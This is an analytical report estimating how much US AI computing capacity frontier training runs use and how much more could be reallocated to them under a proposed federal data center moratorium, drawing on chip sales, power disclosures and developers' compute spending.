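# How much US AI computing capacity frontier training runs use, and how much more could be moved to them

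## The question and the units needed to answer it

Companies train and run AI models on accelerators, which are AI chips such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The most capable models come from a few frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI (now SpaceXAI). These developers use some of their accelerators to train new models and the rest to run experiments and answer users' requests. Hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta that own very large data centers, have many more accelerators. They use these to rank advertisements and posts, or rent them out.

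The share of the US stock that the largest training run uses is worth estimating because it strongly affects how long runs could keep growing if construction of AI data centers stopped. If the largest run used 1% of the accelerators already running in the United States, a later run could be up to a hundred times larger without any new buildings. If it used half of them, a later run could be at most twice as large. At an assumed growth rate of fourfold a year, developers would reach the first limit after a little more than three years and the second after six months. Both limits are too high, since no developer controls the whole national stock and the rest of it is already in use.

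### The moratorium bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) makes the question practical. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. She introduced the House version, which has the same definition and moratorium clause, on June 24. The sponsors want more than relief for the power grid. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Stopping data center construction would pause AI development only to the extent that developers need new data centers, and people disagree about how much they do.

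The bill covers a site of any size that serves "the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also covers a site, whatever its purpose, if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling for the hardware or the means to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds servers. Two Nvidia H100-generation servers, at about 10 kilowatts each, reach the 20-kilowatt threshold. Nearly any large hall of modern accelerators would therefore qualify, and so would some halls that do no AI work. The bill does not define "at scale", so it is unclear whether it covers, for example, a small university cluster.

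For all these sites, the bill would stop "the construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". Such work could neither "commence" nor "proceed", so builders would also have to stop work on half-finished halls. The moratorium would have no fixed end date. It would last until Congress had passed laws that provide for federal review of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the gains, and hold future data centers to conditions on electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union labor. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Congress could take years to pass them all.

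### Would newer chips in an old hall count as upgrading?

Accelerators improve quickly, so an owner who cannot build can still gain capacity by replacing old ones with new ones. It is unclear whether the bill would allow this.

The argument that it would not rests on the Senate bill's definition of an AI data center, which is "all the buildings, equipment, structures, and other stationary items, such as server racks" on a site. A rack of accelerators is therefore part of the data center, and replacing it with a faster one upgrades the data center in the ordinary sense of the word. The moratorium clause also explicitly covers existing sites.

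Other evidence suggests that the bill is aimed at larger works than replacing servers. The official title and the section heading mention only the construction of new data centers. One condition for lifting the moratorium is that communities have the power to approve or reject "the construction or upgrading" of a data center. That power makes sense for an extra hall or a new substation, but much less for a delivery of servers. Ocasio-Cortez's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), described a ban on new construction and on "the expansion of existing data centers". Installing newer chips in the same building, on the same power supply, would increase computing capacity without expanding the data center. The Washington Examiner, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, quoted an even narrower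 clause, on the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", which would leave existing sites alone. That clause is not in the bill as Sanders introduced it.

A court would probably give the bill's operative clause more weight than a heading or a press release, and a wholesale refit looks unlawful under that clause. Many newer accelerators need liquid cooling where older ones used air, and running new coolant pipes through a hall seems clearly to be an upgrade. It is less clear whether smaller jobs would be unlawful, because the bill doesn't define "upgrading" or make an exception for repairs. Replacing a failed server with the current model might count as upgrading, and so might laying cable between two halls to join them for one training run. Enforcement would also be limited. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend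 on compliance, but the bill sets no fines.

Another provision would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Accelerators could then not go into new American data centers or most foreign ones, so existing American data centers would be the only large destination left, provided that swaps were lawful.

The bill does not restrict how owners use the accelerators they already run, so an owner could move them from one job to another the day after enactment. In this report, "reallocation" means moving accelerators that already run from another use to frontier training. A "construction freeze" means any legal halt to building AI data centers and, in the stricter versions, to upgrading them.

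### Where the bill stands

Neither version had left committee by the end of August 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026), a page from a service that tracks legislation, listed 15 Democratic sponsors for the House bill and no action after its referral to the Energy and Commerce and the Foreign Affairs committees. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026) showed the Senate bill pending in the Commerce, Science and Transportation Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor.

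Democrats won a landslide majority in the House and took control of the Senate in the November 3 midterms, after a campaign in which data centers were a major issue. On November 17 a group of House Democrats urged passage of the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill outside the Capitol, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee, spoke there, as did Chellie Pingree of Maine and two members-elect, Adam Hamawy of New Jersey and Will Lawrence of Michigan. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium that month and pressed his party to act before it lost its majority, as Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

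As of early December the bill is not law, and it is about to lapse. Bills that have not passed die when the next Congress begins, on January 3, 2027 (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). The sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs, and their party has not agreed on it. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, said he would try federal "guardrails" first and keep a moratorium as the fallback. Siegel also found in July that neither Hakeem Jeffries nor Chuck Schumer, the party's House and Senate leaders, had endorsed a moratorium. After the election the law firm Mayer Brown, in *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), still judged the newly elected Democrats "not fully aligned" on data centers. Greg Landsman of Ohio is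 preparing a rival package on electricity costs, water and secrecy agreements.

A federal freeze in 2027 is unlikely because President Trump supports the data center build-out, so either he would have to change his mind or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress would have to override his veto. States and localities have gone further. New York has paused state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, and Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) counts at least 100 localities that have approved moratoriums. In Texas, where developers plan to build around 25 to 30% of new US data center capacity, Gina Hinojosa won the governor's race after promising to halt approvals until the legislature acts, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. Developers can respond to a state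 freeze by building in another state, which a national freeze would prevent.

### Units

Analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents rather than by counting accelerators, because a new accelerator can do several times the work of an old one. The specification sheet for Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, lists just under 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second (excluding a higher figure for matrices with many zeros). Each GPU in Nvidia's later GB200 racks can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a hall with 10,000 of them has a capacity of 25,000 H100-equivalents. The unit measures only arithmetic, not memory or the network between chips, though both affect whether an accelerator is useful in a large training run.

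A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes about 2 billion FLOP, which an H100 chip running at its specified speed would finish in a millionth of a second. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip.

Real jobs run slower than the chips' specified speed because chips wait for data and for each other. Utilization is the share of the specified speed that a job achieves. Ten thousand H100s at 30% utilization perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and at 40% they would do the same in 75 days. Developers often calculate with 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's specified speed is half as high, and quote utilization against that lower speed. A utilization of 40% in 16-bit terms is 20% of the 8-bit speed used to define the H100-equivalent, so comparisons that mix the two can be off by a factor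 of two.

Utilities and data center owners measure data centers by their power, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). A typical AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium*. At an average of 1.2 kilowatts per household, that is 120 megawatts, six times the threshold in the bill. An H100, with its share of the server, the network and the cooling, needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports about 700,000 of them. A GPU of the GB200 generation needs perhaps 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt supports 500,000 of those, equivalent to 1.25 million H100s. Converting gigawatts into computing capacity therefore requires knowing how old the chips are. By these rough figures, replacing H100s with GB200-generation GPUs on the same power supply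 could raise a hall's computing capacity by about three quarters, which indicates how much capacity the legal question about swaps could affect.

Companies can reallocate only installed capacity, meaning accelerators operating in data centers. Chips sold but still in warehouses or unfinished data halls do not count, and under a strict freeze they might never run in the United States.

### What counts as training

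"Training" can refer to several kinds of work. The final training run is the run, or sequence of runs, that produces a released model. Before it, researchers test designs on smaller models, generate data and train models that the public never sees. Development compute includes the compute for this earlier work and the final run, which together make up all compute not used to serve users. Inference means running a trained model, and it is called serving when the output goes to users.

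Inference and development overlap. When a developer has a model write a million solutions to mathematics problems and then trains the next model on the best of them, writing the solutions is inference, but its purpose is development. A company's split between training and inference can therefore differ a good deal from its split between development and serving in the same month.

There are several correct answers to how much compute "training" uses. For example, an imaginary developer with a million H100-equivalents might use 500,000 to serve users, 400,000 for experiments and data, and 100,000 for a final training run that lasts three months. Development, including the final run, then takes 50% of the developer's capacity. While the final run lasts, it takes 10% of that capacity and 1% of a national stock of ten million. It takes 2.5% of the developer's computing over the year if the 100,000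 go back to experiments afterwards.

### Use, could and would

People who argue about a freeze often confuse the share of capacity that training uses, the share that companies could move to it, and the share that they would move. The imaginary developer shows how widely these can differ. Its final run uses 100,000 H100-equivalents out of a million, so a run that used all of them would be ten times as large. But suppose that 300,000 of the remaining 900,000 are too old, too scattered or too poorly connected to join one run. The largest possible run would then use 700,000, seven times as many as now. Suppose also that the company will give up some experiments but hardly any paying customers, and so moves only 150,000. The run would then use 250,000, two and a half times as many as now.

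Chip sales, company spending and published training details are all evidence of how much computing capacity frontier training runs use. How much more companies could move to those runs depends on engineering and, for rented accelerators, on contracts. How much they would move depends on the revenue they would give up and on what their rivals do. A small share in use therefore does not establish that there is a large reserve, because companies might be unable or unwilling to move the rest. Even if every accelerator is busy, some may still be available, because a company can give up the value of their current work to use them for training.

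A freeze would change that price. With no new halls to rent, a developer would have more reason to take capacity from its customers for the next training run. But those customers could not find capacity elsewhere either, so they would pay more to keep what they had. What companies do now, while they can still build, is therefore only a partial guide to what they would do under a freeze.

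## How much capacity is installed in the United States, and who uses it

The United States had roughly 8 to 11 million H100-equivalents of installed capacity at the end of 2025, and perhaps 18 to 23 million by the end of September 2026. Both ranges come from subtracting chips not yet switched on from worldwide chip sales, then multiplying the result by an assumed US share of 70%, which is the weakest input. The five frontier developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, or between 38% and 51% of the capacity then running worldwide.

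### From chips sold to chips running

Estimates of the stock of accelerators start with sales, because chip makers report revenue every quarter, while data center owners rarely disclose how many accelerators they run. The *AI Chip Sales* database from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, covers accelerators from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

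Nvidia sold over 13 million of these. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch estimates chip counts from Nvidia's revenue. Epoch takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware, splits it among the chip generations on sale using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company sold 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and the similar H200) for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At $30,000 each, the same revenue would mean only 3.3 million GPUs, so an error in the price leads to an error of about the same size in the count.

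Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China through October 2025, while the revenue model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so if Huang's round numbers were exact, the model would be too low by about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or less than 5% of the world total.

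The counts for Google's and Amazon's chips are less certain. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions in early 2026. In January, Epoch raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. In March, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. The March revision removed about 0.7 million H100-equivalents.

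The database doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this matters little because most of the stock is new. In the January 2026 edition of Epoch AI's quarterly table, sales from 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, the total at the end of 2025 would fall by only 8%. Epoch AI also leaves out the accelerators that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes its total too low, but these are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's.

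The time between sale and use matters much more. After Nvidia books a sale, the chip may still have to go through a server maker's factory, sit in a warehouse and wait for its data hall to get power. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that its hardware took about three months from delivery to start earning revenue. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Other owners waited longer. Overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months in early 2025.

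If every chip takes one quarter to install, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those delivered by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If installation takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. The difference is large because sales are growing quickly. The shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025 add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents, more than a fifth of everything sold since 2022.

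A one-quarter delay is the more likely of the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of half a quarter to two quarters, with one quarter in the middle. It also notes that applying a single typical delay to every chip can understate the running stock. When sales grow fast, chips that owners install immediately make up a large part of what is running, even if many others sit uninstalled for a year. But detailed evidence on delays is scarce, and 12 million remains possible.

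### How much of it stands in the United States

The most detailed evidence by country is about who owns the accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that five American hyperscalers (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. SpaceX, CoreWeave and smaller American companies also own accelerators, so American companies probably own around 80% in total.

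A construction freeze would apply by location, though, and an American company can keep its accelerators in Ireland or Malaysia. If American companies own 80% of the world's capacity and keep seven eighths of it in the United States, the country hosts 70% of the total. The seven eighths is a guess, and if they kept only three quarters, the share would be 60%. For the share to reach 80%, they would have to keep nearly everything in the United States, or foreign companies would have to own a lot of capacity there. A range of 60 to 80% for the US share therefore seems reasonable.

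Customs records are more direct evidence of location, because most accelerators are made in Asia and cross a border to reach American data centers. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an explorer that uses such records to estimate national shares. However, the records can mislead, because a country can import servers and then send them on to another. The 70% used here is based on ownership and a guess about location, and could well need correcting in light of customs data.

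If 70% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 were in the United States, the country had 8.4 to 11.2 million. A share of 60 to 80% widens the range to about 7 to 13 million.

### The stock in late 2026

Extending these figures to September 2026 requires extrapolating from sales growth. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26% a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate, sales would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 to about 5.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, 7.1 million in the second and 9.0 million in the third. With the 20 million sold earlier, the total would be about 42 million by the end of September.

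| End of | Sold worldwide (millions of H100-equivalents) | Running worldwide | Running in the US, at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 20 | 12–16 | 8–11 |
| March 2026 | 26 | 16–20 | 11–14 |
| June 2026 | 33 | 20–26 | 14–18 |
| September 2026 | 42 | 26–33 | 18–23 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 53 | 33–42 | 23–29 |

The ranges in the table reflect only the delay between sale and use. If the American share were 60 to 80%, the September figure would be 15 to 26 million.

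Two newer findings support the extrapolation. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that refers to the whole stock, the 16 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 grew to about 42 million by September 2026, which matches the table. It also reported that Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. Google's chips had accounted for just under 1 million in the last quarter of 2025, and they stayed near that level for two quarters before doubling, which put them almost exactly on the 2.5-fold trend.

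The result doesn't depend much on the growth rate. If quarterly sales doubled each year, the total at the end of September would be 39 million, and if they tripled, it would be 44 million. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of July.

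Power use provides a cruder check. A mixed 2025 fleet delivers about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, so the 20 to 26 million running in June would need 21 to 28 gigawatts, not counting cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide draw of AI computing at "tens of gigawatts" in July 2026. That fits the estimate, but it would also fit a stock twice as large.

### The five frontier developers

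Companies that use accelerators often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on about 700,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon owns on a campus in Indiana. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs own huge fleets of accelerators but also need them for other purposes.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) therefore counts the capacity that each developer can use, whoever owns it. It includes research, training and serving. It covers accelerators that are running and available to the developer, even if some of them sit idle for part of the day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave these estimates for the end of 2025:

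| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's fleet and a rough guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A rival's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's fleet and a rough guess at the lab's share |
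| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its data centers |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. That is 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if installation takes one quarter, or 51% of the 12 million running if it takes two. The 51% figure is slightly too high because the longer delay would also shrink Google's and Meta's running fleets, which would lower the estimates for their labs. Adjusting for this reduces the total to about 5.7 million and the share to 47%.

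The true total is probably between 5 and 7.3 million if the errors in the five estimates are independent. They may not be, because several of the estimates rely on the same assumptions about chips and delays.

The developers' share of American capacity is harder to estimate because we don't know how much of their 6.1 million is in the United States. If all of it is, they use 55% of the 11.2 million running there assuming a one-quarter delay, or 73% of the 8.4 million running assuming a two-quarter delay. These are upper limits, because developers also rent capacity abroad. At these limits, the share of capacity left over would be much smaller in the United States than worldwide.

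### How 1.9 gigawatts becomes 1.74 million H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. To convert the 2025 figure into computing capacity, Epoch AI has to decide what the gigawatts measure and which chips they power.

OpenAI's figure could be the power of the servers and network alone, known as IT power, or of the whole facility, including cooling. A facility needs 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as its IT equipment. The analysts assign a 90% probability to IT power, partly because technology companies usually quote it and partly because the other reading would give OpenAI surprisingly little capacity, just over 1 million H100-equivalents. They also allow for rounding and for errors in the figure, which they think is more likely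 to be too low than too high. After these adjustments, their median estimate is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval from 1,441 to 2,291.

OpenAI used Nvidia GPUs almost exclusively in 2025 and rented most of them on multi-year contracts. The analysts therefore assume that the GPUs it added each year had the same mix of models as Nvidia's sales about one quarter earlier. On this assumption, OpenAI had about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells by the end of 2025. Including its share of the server and other IT equipment, a Hopper GPU needs about 1.45 kilowatts and a GPU in a GB200 rack about 2.09, slightly more than the rougher figures in the previous section.

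A group of 148 Hoppers and 100 Blackwells needs 424 kilowatts. Each Blackwell counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so the group has a capacity of 401 H100-equivalents, or 945 per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would support 1.84 million H100-equivalents. The full model gives a lower median, 1.74 million, because it also includes Nvidia's older A100s and newer GB300s, both of which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the GB200.

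A second estimate uses press reports of OpenAI's cloud computing bills instead of the power figures. The company spent $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025 and, if it grew smoothly, reached an annual rate of about $24 billion by the end of December. The analysts divide that rate by the cost of renting an H100-equivalent and get 1.64 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. This implies a price of about $1.70 an hour for each, slightly above the $1.30 to $1.60 that the analysts derive for long contracts from an August 2025 survey by SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm.

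The two estimates differ by only 6%, though the methods can't be expected to agree this closely. For the end of 2024, the estimate based on the cloud bill is 506,000 H100-equivalents, about a third more than the 384,000 based on the power disclosure. Still, the 6% difference makes it unlikely that the power figure OpenAI disclosed includes cooling.

Both methods probably leave out the accelerators Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Counting them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, but OpenAI doesn't control them, so it could not move them to a training run.

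### The other four estimates

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain. Its main source is an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI has an interest in how its rival looks to investors, so Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. About half of that power probably went to Trainium2 chips, which do roughly a quarter less computing per megawatt than the rest of Anthropic's chips.

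Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does. It reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2025, or 42% of OpenAI's bill, but according to the memo it had nearly three quarters of OpenAI's power. If its capacity were proportional to its spending, it would have had about 0.73 million H100-equivalents. The higher estimate is more plausible, because two Amazon campuses that Anthropic probably used, in Indiana and Mississippi, had 0.5 to 0.7 million between them, and Anthropic also rented significant numbers of Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs. Its spending could be low for its capacity because Amazon's and Google's own chips are cheaper to rent than Nvidia's, and because it may have added much of the capacity late in the year.

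The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs depend on how much of their parent companies' computing capacity each lab gets. The analysts assume about half in each case and describe Meta's share as "vibe-sy". This uncertainty is why the two estimates have the widest intervals relative to their size.

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has described its two Memphis data centers, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, in detail. Together they had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the company probably rented between 30,000 and 120,000 more. The documentation now gives a median of 635,000 for SpaceXAI, up from 615,000 in the September announcement, but the difference is too small to affect the total.

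### Everyone else

If 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025, about 10 million of them were not available to the five developers. That remainder includes about 2.7 million that Google and Meta had running outside their frontier labs, though some of Google's share went to Anthropic and is already in Anthropic's total. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, of which perhaps 0.8 million were running. Microsoft may have used up to 0.4 million to serve OpenAI's models. That leaves about 6 million, more than a third of the total, and no public source breaks them down by user.

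Epoch AI lists likely users of this capacity but doesn't estimate each one's share. They include smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly released models such as DeepSeek's, and users of AI for images, sound, biology and robotics. Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models, on an unknown scale. Most of these users probably rent from cloud companies.

It is also unclear how much of this capacity is being used. Sales data show how many accelerators buyers received, and power data show how many a site can run, but neither measures utilization. Some of the 6 million could be idle for much of the day, and some may not be installed yet, since the figure would fall to about 3 million if installation took two quarters.

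### How fast the shares are changing

OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.10 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 0.39 million a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. This is roughly fourfold growth a year, with a threefold increase from more power and the rest from more efficient chips. The five developers together had about 1.5 million at the end of 2024, so their total grew about 4.2-fold in 2025. The estimates for 2024 are even less certain than those for 2025, especially for Google DeepMind, whose interval runs from 0.2 to 0.8 million.

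The world stock roughly tripled in 2025, so the developers' share of it must have risen by about 40%, from around 27% to 38% if installation takes one quarter. Everyone else's capacity also grew about 2.5-fold. The developers gained share mainly by getting more of the new chips, without having to take many running accelerators from other users. Their rising share is therefore poor evidence that reallocation would be easy under a freeze, when there would be few new chips to compete for.

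Some running capacity did change hands in 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Until then, SpaceX had used both data centers for its own models. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, also about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Google from October. These deals moved accelerators from one frontier developer to another, or to another's parent company, so they did little to raise the combined share of the five.

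New capacity was still the main source of growth. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Epoch AI reports that some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If each had 5.5 gigawatts and matched the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, together they would have 10.4 million H100-equivalents. If their computing capacity instead grew fourfold from the 2025 estimates, they would have 11.7 million. Either total would be between a quarter and just over a third of the 33 to 42 million that should then be running worldwide, compared with 18 to 24% at the end of 2025.

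Their plans for later years depend even more on construction. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Even if chips were no more efficient than in 2025, that would be about 19 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

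## How developers divide their compute between customers, research and final training runs

Frontier developers probably use most of their computing capacity for work other than final training runs. At OpenAI, the best-documented case, final runs took about 7% of compute spending in 2024. Serving users took about 26%, and the other two thirds went to experiments, data generation and models it never released. At Anthropic, development and internal use took at least two thirds of compute spending in the first half of 2026, but the company hasn't disclosed how much of that went to final runs.

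These are shares of spending, because companies report dollars and rarely report accelerators or FLOP.

### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, with $1.8 billion going to inference and $5 billion to development, according to Epoch AI. The company owned hardly any accelerators that year, so its cloud bill covers nearly all the computing it used. The figures come from documents OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which journalists later saw, so the spending for the last quarter was a projection.

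The $5 billion also depends on an accounting assumption. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but they spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which would mean OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024. If the period was three years, development would have cost $6 billion. How OpenAI separates training from research is also unclear, so only the sum of the two is useful.

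The inference figure of $1.8 billion looks plausible, because OpenAI had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2024 and spending half of that on serving users would leave a reasonable margin. But the figure excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. If Microsoft spent the same amount, inference would be 42% of the combined total instead of 26%. Epoch AI thinks Microsoft may have spent less, because its products reportedly earned less.

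OpenAI probably split its compute about evenly between development and inference in 2025, though the evidence is thin. The podcaster Dwarkesh wrote in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* (2026) that inference was "certainly closer to 50% if not higher now". He cites Epoch AI for the 2024 share but gives no source for the newer one. If half of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025 went to each, its spending on inference grew about 4.5-fold in a year and its spending on development grew about 60%. Even with that shift toward inference, OpenAI could have served far more users without taking any accelerators away from its researchers.

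### The $500 million for final training runs

OpenAI doesn't disclose the cost of its final runs, so Epoch AI estimated it. The estimate covers models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. This window is one quarter later than the spending, to allow for the time between training and release. The estimate excludes the smaller "derisking runs" that prepare for a final run.

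The largest of these models was GPT-4.5. OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024, and the analysts had better evidence about the cluster than about the total FLOP. They therefore multiplied the number of accelerators by the length of the run and the rental price:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona
- 90 to 165 days
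- $1.50 to $3 for each H100 per hour

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 accelerators, 122 days and $2.12 an hour. They give 185 million accelerator-hours and a cost of about $390 million. The low end of every range gives a cost of $130 million, and the high end gives $1.2 billion.

For the other models, the analysts estimated total FLOP and converted it into dollars. They put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training at the midpoint of that range would cost about $45 million, assuming 30% utilization in 16-bit terms and the same rental price. Other models are harder to estimate. The range for Sora Turbo, a video generator, spans a factor of 100. For o1 and OpenAI's other early reasoning models, the analysts assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model.

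The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, or 10% of development spending. GPT-4.5 accounts for about four fifths of that, so the 10% figure depends mostly on the estimated cost of one run. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in late February 2025. If it had waited until April, the model would have fallen outside the window and the share would have been about 2%. If the GPT-4.5 run cost $1.2 billion, it alone accounted for 24% of development spending.

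An annual share also doesn't show how much of a developer's capacity a run takes while it lasts. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 390,000 a year later, so it may have had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024. A run on 63,000 H100s would have taken nearly a third of that. The cloud bill suggests a larger fleet. At $2.12 an hour for each H100, $6.8 billion would rent about 366,000 of them for the whole year, and the run would have taken about a sixth of those.

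Final training runs took a tenth of OpenAI's development spending for the year, so a single run using all of that year's development compute could have been about ten times as large as the year's final runs combined. But it would have had to last all year, with no experiments alongside it. If OpenAI had moved all its development compute to GPT-4.5 for the four months that run took, it could have made the run only about two to four times larger.

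### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, is a more recent and more reliable source. Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in it, but not for false figures leaked to journalists.

Anthropic's prospectus gives two of the numbers needed to break down its compute spending. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*. The cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion. Tom's Hardware calculated the rest of the breakdown in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

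| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Prospectus |
| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Prospectus |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware |

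The last line is the total minus the two lines above it. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, since the cost of revenue may include expenses other than compute. The estimate for free access, which probably comes from the sales and marketing budget, is also an upper limit. Training, research and internal use therefore took at least 66%.

*AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS, relays a Financial Times report that about 25% of Anthropic's compute goes to paying customers and the rest to research and training. The 25% is close to the prospectus's figure for paying customers, but the rest also includes compute for people who use Claude for free.

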